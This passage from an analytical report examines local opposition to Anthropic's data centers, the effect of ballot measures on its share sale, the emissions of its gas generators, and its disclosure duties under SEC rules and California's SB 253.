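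Polls are a weaker measure of how strongly people feel, because someone who tells a pollster they are opposed may never attend a hearing. Online petitions have a similar weakness. According to TechSpot, a petition against a proposed Tennessee project gathered more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, but signing takes a minute and signers don't have to live in Tennessee.

### Moratoriums in the states and counties

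Governments are increasingly acting before any developer applies. More than 300 data-center bills reached state legislatures in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, issued an order on data centers. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that both Republican and Democratic states have passed targeted measures.

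Two of the strongest state actions came in New York and Texas, where Anthropic has announced data centers. New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched the first statewide moratorium, due to last a year, on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data-center projects and a statewide pause on grid connections, which makes on-site generation more attractive.

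Local rules vary more. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium although nobody had proposed a data center there. Independence County, Arkansas, worried about its water supply, imposed one that lasts through 2031. A Texas county, however, rescinded its ban after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

On June 30, 2026, Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new data-center construction for 18 months while officials write land-use rules and environmental standards. The pause should end in late December 2027. A two-year construction project planned for a July 2026 start, for example, would have opened in mid-2028. Now it can't open before 2030, and will probably open later because it will need approval under rules that don't exist yet.

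At Anthropic's average revenue, 1 GW that arrives 18 months late would mean about $20 billion in lost sales, or about $4 billion on the cautious assumption used for the gas generators. But most developers would look for land in another county rather than wait, so the cost of one moratorium is the difference between the first site and the next best one. That cost rises as more counties adopt moratoriums, because the remaining sites tend to be farther from power lines and pipelines and more expensive to buy. A company that has already signed a 20-year agreement for a particular site can't easily move.

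### The November elections

Data centers also became a campaign issue, including in Florida's primary. In its September briefing, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides who wins. Each party has politicians on both sides of the issue.

Votes on ballot measures are more direct evidence of public opinion. After the November 3 vote, Ballotpedia, which tracks US elections, found that majorities had supported tighter limits in at least 46 of about 50 local measures. In September, Data Center Watch had counted only 17 measures that had advanced. Communities may have added many measures after that count, or the two groups may define the measures differently.

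The measures covered zoning, noise, energy and water use, and financial guarantees in return for tax breaks. Some required voters to approve new projects. Under such a rule, a developer has to wait for the next suitable election, which could be a year or more away, and persuade thousands of voters instead of a handful of council members. If those voters resembled the ones in the September poll, the developer would need to win over nearly all of the undecided voters and some opponents.

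The success rate above 90% probably overstates opposition nationwide, because measures reach the ballot where residents have organized or officials are already worried. There were also only about 50 votes, in a country with more than 3,000 counties. Still, the results show that opposition extended from polls to actual votes, which take more effort than answering a pollster.

### The argument for building

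President Trump has dismissed the opposition, saying that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). He also called the resistance "a China PR thing", a claim experts told PolitiFact was exaggerated. Foreign accounts may well amplify the arguments online, but they can't explain a dispute between neighbors and a state engineer over a particular well.

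Oracle makes a more substantial argument in its letter to New Mexico's regulators. It expects Project Jupiter to create about 4,000 construction jobs and support 1,500 jobs afterward. It estimates that construction will add $384 million a year to the county's economy and that the finished campus will produce $113 million a year in direct output. It also lists $360 million in payments to the county for schools, infrastructure and local services, and $50 million for water systems. Oracle also says the United States needs such sites to stay at the forefront of AI.

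These are Oracle's own estimates, from a letter requesting a permit. "Project-supported" jobs can include work at suppliers and local shops, so the campus itself may employ far fewer than 1,500 people. The letter does not include the number of years over which the county will receive the $360 million. Even so, the payment matters in a county of about 220,000 people because it amounts to more than $1,600 per resident.

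The $360 million is a small sum for the companies involved, only slightly more than the developer says it would lose from a single month of delay. If that claim is even roughly right, the developer could have offered the county several times as much and still gained by opening six months earlier. Anthropic's promise to cover increases in electricity prices is based on similar reasoning, but it offers little to someone who objects to exhaust, noise or a dry well.

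If the United States does need much more computing capacity, some communities have to host it, but each has a reason to hope another will. Residents bear the construction traffic and pollution, while most of the people who benefit from the models live elsewhere. Calling the residents backward probably widens that gap, but higher payments can narrow it.

### The fall in AI shares and the price of Anthropic's

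Shares in AI companies fell after the election. Some commentators inferred that the ballot results had frightened investors. Reports also linked the fall to a lower expected valuation for Anthropic, which was about two weeks from pricing its shares.

The fall and the votes happened close together, but the timing does not show that one caused the other. The same election decided control of Congress, and investors were also reacting to companies' results and spending plans. A better test would compare companies that still need many new sites with those that already own large data centers. Local limits should hurt the first group more and could help the second by making existing capacity scarcer. A similar fall in both groups would suggest another cause.

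Anthropic's own share sale provides firmer evidence. Its amendment of November 10, a week after the election, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued the company at roughly $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion. The final price of $83 valued it at $1.5 trillion. At the middle of the range, the 825 million shares then on offer would have raised about $61 billion, some $20 billion less than the sale brought in.

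Investors who paid $83 knew how the November votes had gone and could read the warnings about local opposition in the prospectus. The bankers may have set the price range lower because of the votes. If so, the effect could have lasted about a week, since demand had more than made up for it by November 18. The price shows that investors were willing to accept the risk along with everything else about the company, but it doesn't prove that they thought the risk was small.

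### Whether opponents have stopped an Anthropic project

No public report identifies a data center serving Anthropic that local opposition has blocked, or delayed by a stated length of time. In one of the two nearest cases, Indiana ordered work to stop on part of the New Carlisle site over wetlands. In the other, a planned Australian project has met overwhelming opposition, but there is no report that anyone has stopped it.

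The absence is weak evidence, because Data Center Watch sells its list of projects instead of publishing it, and developers often hide the tenant's name until late in the process. A county can reject a site meant for Anthropic without anyone outside the deal learning who it was for. The orders in New York and Texas could also have slowed Anthropic's projects there without a local fight that reporters would notice.

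The events of 2026 strongly support the filing's general statement that data centers have caused controversy and regulatory scrutiny. If one of those state orders had already delayed an important Anthropic site before the share sale, that statement might have been too vague to protect the company.

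## Greenhouse gas emissions and what Anthropic must disclose

Most opponents of data centers object to local harm, such as noise, higher bills or a dry well. Carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a generator releases it, so it seldom decides a zoning vote. Climate change can still cost Anthropic money, because extreme weather can interrupt the data centers it uses, and because regulators, customers and investors can penalize it for its emissions. These risks don't always go together. For example, a data center that runs on hydropower emits very little, but it can lose its electricity in a drought.

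### How extreme weather interrupts data centers

Cooling is harder in hot weather because a dry cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to the difference in temperature between the liquid from the chips and the outside air. If the liquid is at 45 degrees Celsius, the difference is 20 degrees on a 25-degree day but only 5 degrees on a 40-degree day, so the cooler removes about a quarter as much heat with the same fans. Operators have to remove the rest with refrigeration or evaporation.

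Gas turbines also produce less power in hot weather, because hot air is thinner and less of it passes through the machine. A typical turbine loses about 0.7% of its output for each degree above 15 degrees Celsius. At 35 degrees, 1.7 GW of turbines would lose about 240 MW, when cooling needs the most power. Reciprocating engines usually lose less output in the heat, which is a reason to prefer them in Texas.

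Several cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up failed at a Google data center in London on July 19, 2022, the day Britain first recorded 40 degrees Celsius. According to Google's incident report, engineers shut down part of the site to protect the machines, which interrupted some customers' cloud services. Oracle had a similar failure in London the same day.

Drought can affect a data center through a distant power plant. In the summer of 2010, the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies Memphis, cut output at its Browns Ferry nuclear plant for weeks because the river that cools it was too warm. Storms can also disrupt the gas supply. During the 2021 freeze, Texas gas production fell by nearly half as wells and equipment froze, so an on-site gas generator might not have kept a data center running. Scientists disagree about whether climate change makes such freezes more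 likely. Wildfire smoke can travel hundreds of miles and clog the filters of buildings that use outside air for cooling, as Amazon's do for most of the year.

Insurance spreads some of these costs to sites that never have a disaster. In 2023 State Farm stopped taking new applications for home and business property insurance in California, partly because of wildfires. Landlords own the Anthropic Direct buildings, but tenants often pay for insurance under commercial leases. If the buildings and chips at a 1 GW site were worth $40 billion, a premium increase of 0.1% of their value would cost $40 million a year.

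These amounts are small compared with the cost of opening late. At Anthropic's average revenue of $13.6 billion per gigawatt, a week-long shutdown of a 1 GW site would cost about $260 million in sales, or 4% of the cost of a six-month delay. Anthropic could also move some work to other sites. The danger would be greater if one heat wave or storm hit several large sites at once. That becomes more likely as the company concentrates its data centers where gas and land are easiest to get.

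### What Anthropic has published about its emissions

Raimonde and Maxwell found that by August 2026 Anthropic had not disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, published a sustainability report or pledged to reach net zero, which means cutting emissions as far as possible and removing an amount equal to the rest. Anthropic does not appear to have published an emissions total or a reduction target since then, in the filing or elsewhere. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have net-zero goals and report their emissions, which are rising quickly because of data centers.

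A spokesperson told Raimonde and Maxwell that Anthropic was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, to calculate its company-wide emissions. Anthropic had also hired a sustainability specialist from Salesforce and advertised for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting.

Anthropic has made one financial commitment on climate. In June, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), it joined Google, Stripe and other buyers in promising $915 million for carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it. Frontier, the coalition that manages the money, did not give Anthropic's share. It reported that carbon removal companies had delivered tens of thousands of tons in four years, while a single large gas plant emits millions of tons a year. At an illustrative $200 a tonne, the $915 million would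 remove about 4.6 million tonnes.

Some of the delay is understandable. Maura Hodge, who leads sustainability work at the accounting firm KPMG, told Raimonde and Maxwell that there is no standard method yet for measuring the emissions from training a model or making its chips. But the carbon dioxide from a gas generator is easy to calculate from its fuel bill, so the lack of a standard method can't explain why there is no figure for electricity and fuel.

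### What the generators could emit

The 1.7 GW of generators that Anthropic reportedly bought would burn about 101 million MMBtu of gas a year at 80% of capacity. Burning 1 MMBtu releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the generators would emit about 5.4 million tonnes a year. The table shows how emissions vary with the generators' output and efficiency.

| Case | Capacity used | Btu per kilowatt-hour | Carbon dioxide a year (million tonnes) |
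|---|---|---|---|
| Large engines | 80% | 8,500 | 5.4 |
| Large engines, used less after a grid connection | 50% | 8,500 | 3.4 |
| Simple-cycle turbines | 80% | 10,000 | 6.3 |
| Modern combined-cycle plant of the same size | 80% | 6,500 | 4.1 |

The US grid emits roughly 0.37 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour on average, so generating the electricity in the first case on the grid would emit about 4.4 million tonnes. The generators would emit about a fifth more. The real difference may be smaller, because utilities often meet new demand by running gas plants.

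These figures leave out methane, the main component of natural gas and a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. If 2% of the gas leaked from wells and pipelines before reaching the generators, the leaks would add the equivalent of about 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, measured by warming over a century. Engines also emit a little unburned methane.

Google reported total emissions of 14.3 million tonnes for 2023, including those of its suppliers. Anthropic's generators alone would emit more than a third as much. Google's *direct* emissions were only about 80,000 tonnes, because it bought nearly all its electricity instead of generating it. Anthropic's generators would emit nearly 70 times that.

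If Anthropic's computing totals 15 GW in 2028, runs at 80% on average and uses electricity as clean as today's grid, its electricity would cause very roughly 39 million tonnes of emissions a year, 2.7 times Google's 2023 total. Delays, cleaner power or unused capacity could make the figure much lower, and heavy use of on-site gas would make it higher.

A government could charge for these emissions. At an illustrative $50 a tonne, the charge would cost Anthropic $270 million a year, which is two-thirds of the generators' estimated fuel bill but about 1% of the revenue from 1.7 GW of computing. A national charge looks unlikely soon, since the Trump administration has repealed the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. The repeal removed the basis for many federal climate rules.

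Heatmap News reports that ending the federal rules could let people sue over greenhouse gas emissions again. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked such a lawsuit against power companies because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating their emissions. If such lawsuits were allowed, a company that owned 1.7 GW of gas generators could be sued, although older power companies with far larger emissions would be more obvious targets.

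### The criticism around the share sale

Worland sees Anthropic's reliance on gas as part of a larger change in the economy. He writes that AI has absorbed so much money and attention that climate ventures now have to tie themselves to the AI boom. He says competition pushed Anthropic from shared data centers to dedicated ones, and that the company said little about the climate consequences.

*Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* (Yoder, 2026) contrasts this silence with Anthropic's emphasis on responsibility. It cites a report that the biggest US data centers emit about as much carbon dioxide as countries like Bolivia or Denmark. Denmark emits roughly 27 million tonnes a year, about as much as 7 GW of gas engines running continuously, so the comparison probably combines several campuses or includes planned generation.

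On November 9, Climate Power, a campaign group that promotes clean energy and opposes President Trump's energy policies, accused Anthropic of having a bigger air-pollution footprint than xAI and SpaceX, citing its own tracker (*Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk*, 2026). The group's president, Lori Lodes, said Anthropic had been "one of the cleaner companies" when the tracking began.

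The press release gives no totals. It also doesn't explain how the tracker assigns power plants to companies or whether it counts planned ones, and the ranking depends on both choices. The tracker could assign the Southaven turbines to SpaceX, which runs them, or divide them between SpaceX and Anthropic, which rents some of the chips. Whether it counts planned plants matters even more. Better Data Center Project estimates 2.5 GW of on-site gas for Anthropic, more than the roughly 1.8 GW regulators counted at Southaven in July, but much of Anthropic's capacity has yet to open, while turbines at Southaven were already running.

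The release is also ambiguous about the generators. Its first sentence says the $3.4 billion purchase is making Anthropic one of the worst polluters, but Lodes says it will make an existing problem worse. Carbon dioxide emissions also don't show how much a plant pollutes the air, because two plants that burn the same amount of gas emit nearly the same carbon dioxide, but good catalysts can cut one plant's nitrogen oxides by 90% or more. Climate Power may be right about planned capacity, but the release doesn't establish that people near Anthropic's data centers now breathe more pollution than people in Southaven.

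Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. When asked about the Memphis turbines in August, its spokesperson said the company was engaging with community members and officials there, including the mayor.

As the sale approached, Greenpeace strategist Charlie Cray accused Anthropic of asking ordinary investors to join it in "throwing the planet into the climate furnace" (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *In response to Anthropic’s public stock offering*). Members of Climate Defiance, Sunrise NYC and other groups demonstrated outside Nasdaq on the morning of the listing, according to Hendrix (2026), *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*. Some held signs reading "Freeze AI", so climate was one complaint among several.

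### Whether AI could save more than it emits

The best reply to these critics is that AI may cut emissions elsewhere, an opportunity Anthropic raises in its filing. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications could reduce emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, for example through better control of factories, buildings and power grids. It expected data centers worldwide to cause 300 million to 500 million tonnes of emissions.

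If Anthropic's computing caused 39 million tonnes of emissions a year, its models would have to account for about 3% of the potential savings to offset them. That seems possible for one of the leading AI companies. But much of the potential comes from specialized control software that needs far less computing than a large language model. The agency also warned that companies may not adopt these uses, and that cheaper energy services can lead people to use more of them. Oil companies can also use the same models to find and produce oil more cheaply.

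Anthropic could support its case by publishing its emissions and examples of measured savings. Without them, investors cannot compare the emissions with the savings. Its customers have a similar problem. Sasha Luccioni, who assesses the climate effects of AI models, told Raimonde and Maxwell that many companies want to consider sustainability when choosing AI but are "just flying blind."

### What federal rules require

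No SEC rule in force requires Anthropic to publish an emissions total. In 2010, the SEC issued guidance on how its existing disclosure rules apply to climate change. Companies may have to discuss climate laws, international agreements, physical damage, and indirect effects such as changes in demand or reputation, but only if those subjects are material to the company. Anthropic's warnings cover most of them without giving figures. Even if the SEC withdrew the guidance, the general duty to disclose material risks would remain.

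The SEC adopted a much more detailed rule in March 2024. It would have required only larger listed companies to report emissions, and only when those emissions were material. West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* overstates the rule's scope by saying that all public companies would have had to disclose their emissions. The rule would also have required companies to describe how they manage climate risks and, above certain thresholds, to report the costs of severe weather in the notes to their financial statements.

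The rule would not have required an emissions total in Anthropic's IPO filing. Anthropic identifies itself on the S-1's cover page as a "non-accelerated filer", a category that the rule exempted from emissions reporting. A company generally leaves that category only after a year of public reporting, so Anthropic's first emissions disclosure would probably have come in early 2028, in its annual report for 2027. It would have had to disclose material climate risks sooner.

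The SEC's climate disclosure rule never took effect. The agency suspended it during lawsuits, then proposed rescinding it in June 2026, according to 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*. 3BL Media's *The SEC Steps Back From Climate Rules* reports that the public had 60 days to comment. A group of state financial officers supported the proposal, which supporters expect to save companies more than $7.9 billion. Public pension fund managers opposed it, arguing that the rule would provide information they can't always get otherwise, as Chemnick (2026) reports in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*. Investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

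The lack of a federal requirement also helps protect Anthropic from a Section 11 lawsuit over the missing emissions total. Anthropic's quoted warnings don't claim that it is a low-carbon company, a claim the omission could have made misleading. A shareholder would probably have a weak case over emissions unless Anthropic had understated a material cost that they would cause.

### California's emissions law

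California goes further than the SEC. Its Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) requires US companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their emissions every year, including emissions outside California. Ropes & Gray notes that companies must follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard. The protocol divides emissions into three scopes, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines:

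- Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that the company owns or controls.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those of its suppliers and customers.

California originally set a deadline of August 10, 2026 for the first reports. In June its air regulator, the California Air Resources Board, moved the deadline to November 10, according to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*. WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on October 12. The first reports had to cover only Scope 1 and 2 emissions, with Scope 3 due in 2027.

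Raimonde and Maxwell expected Anthropic to report in November, and the company said it was preparing to comply, but it may not have had to report this year. Fenwick, a law firm writing before the final regulation, said the law covers companies whose revenue exceeds $1 billion in two consecutive years. Anthropic has said its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, so its 2024 revenue must have been lower. If the regulator applies the test to 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's first required report is due in 2027. Fenwick also describes a first-year exception for companies that were not collecting emissions data, or planning to, in December 2024.

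No SB 253 report from Anthropic appears to be public. One filed by the November deadline could have reached investors eight days before the company priced its shares.

### Which emissions count as Anthropic's

The scopes matter because Anthropic gets its computing under very different types of contract. Raimonde and Maxwell report that Anthropic might classify emissions from rented data centers as Scope 3, which would leave most of its footprint out of the first reports. The table applies the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's definitions to each type of contract, but the classification at a particular site would depend on who controls the equipment.

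| Arrangement | Likely scope for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Scope 3 |
| Capacity rented from SpaceX in Memphis | Scope 3, if SpaceX controls the equipment |
| Leased chips in an Anthropic Direct building with grid power | Scope 2, if Anthropic controls the chips |
| The same building with a partner's gas plant | Scope 2, for the electricity it buys |
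| Gas generators that Anthropic owns and runs | Scope 1 |

Anthropic's move toward dedicated data centers could therefore make its emissions much more visible, even if the total stayed the same. The 5.4 million tonnes from the reported generators would probably count as Scope 1 if Anthropic ran them, while the same amount from a cloud provider's plant would count as Scope 3.

Companies have more choice in how they report Scope 2 emissions. Under the protocol, they report one figure based on the average grid in each location and another that reflects their purchases of clean power. A company whose data center runs on gas-heavy electricity at night can report low emissions under the second method if it buys enough certificates from a solar farm. Critics call this greenwashing, and Heatmap News reports that the protocol's managers are revising the rules. Certificates can't lower reported Scope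 1 emissions, so Anthropic would have to report all the carbon dioxide from gas it burned itself.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

Business groups challenged SB 253, arguing that it violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. On November 9, one day before the deadline, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that the state could keep requiring Scope 1 and 2 reports. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court considered these factual statements about a company's own operations commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily. The judges compared them to "product warnings in capital markets" and accepted evidence that mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

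The court found the Scope 3 requirement likely unconstitutional. It reasoned that these emissions come from other companies' conduct, that estimates of them are often imprecise, and that their link to investment decisions is too weak. That reasoning fits Anthropic poorly because its cloud suppliers' emissions come largely from electricity for a service central to its business, and a rise in the price of that electricity could raise Anthropic's costs. The ruling still covers those emissions along with the rest of Scope 3.

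The decision is preliminary. A lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, Morrison Foerster expects that California would probably lose the power to enforce any of the law. Either side can also seek further review.

The panel also ruled against Senate Bill 261 (SB 261), which would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate-related financial risks every two years. The courts had already blocked its enforcement in November 2025, and the block remains in place (Mirza, 2026, *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision*). For Anthropic, SB 261 would have been the more useful law on heat, drought and wildfire, because companies would have to describe these risks and their plans for dealing with them.

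The maximum penalty under SB 253 is $500,000 a year, about four minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A public record of noncompliance would probably matter more to the company than the fine. Raimonde and Maxwell report that an EU directive would make AI companies disclose all their emissions by 2029, but the EU has already narrowed and delayed it.

### Why investors are unlikely to force disclosure

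Shareholders can demand information that the law doesn't require, but that pressure has weakened because ESG funds went from large inflows in 2021 to withdrawals in 2025. These funds are the buyers most likely to make disclosure a condition of investing, and a company loses less by ignoring them when they have less money to invest. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares without publishing an emissions total.

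Some investors still press companies to disclose their emissions. About a quarter of shareholders at the largest technology companies have recently voted for better climate disclosure, Jonas Kron of Trillium Asset Management told Raimonde and Maxwell. That share is lower than in the early 2020s but higher than before the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Trillium was reviewing whether its criteria allowed it to invest in Anthropic. Kristin Hull of Nia Impact Capital said European investors were still asking about emissions, and blamed the American retreat on fear of retaliation.

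Ordinary shareholders would have little formal power at Anthropic. According to the S-1's cover page, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If that company opposed a climate proposal, the proposal would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. With support from a quarter of the remaining votes, it would receive about 12.5% of the total. Such proposals are usually nonbinding, but companies can face pressure to respond to them. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) reports that the SEC is moving to make even these proposals more difficult.

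A large company that reports its Scope 3 emissions needs emissions figures from its suppliers, including those that sell it AI. Questions from corporate customers, particularly in Europe, may therefore affect Anthropic's sales more than the scrutiny from "the investment community" that Anthropic warns about.
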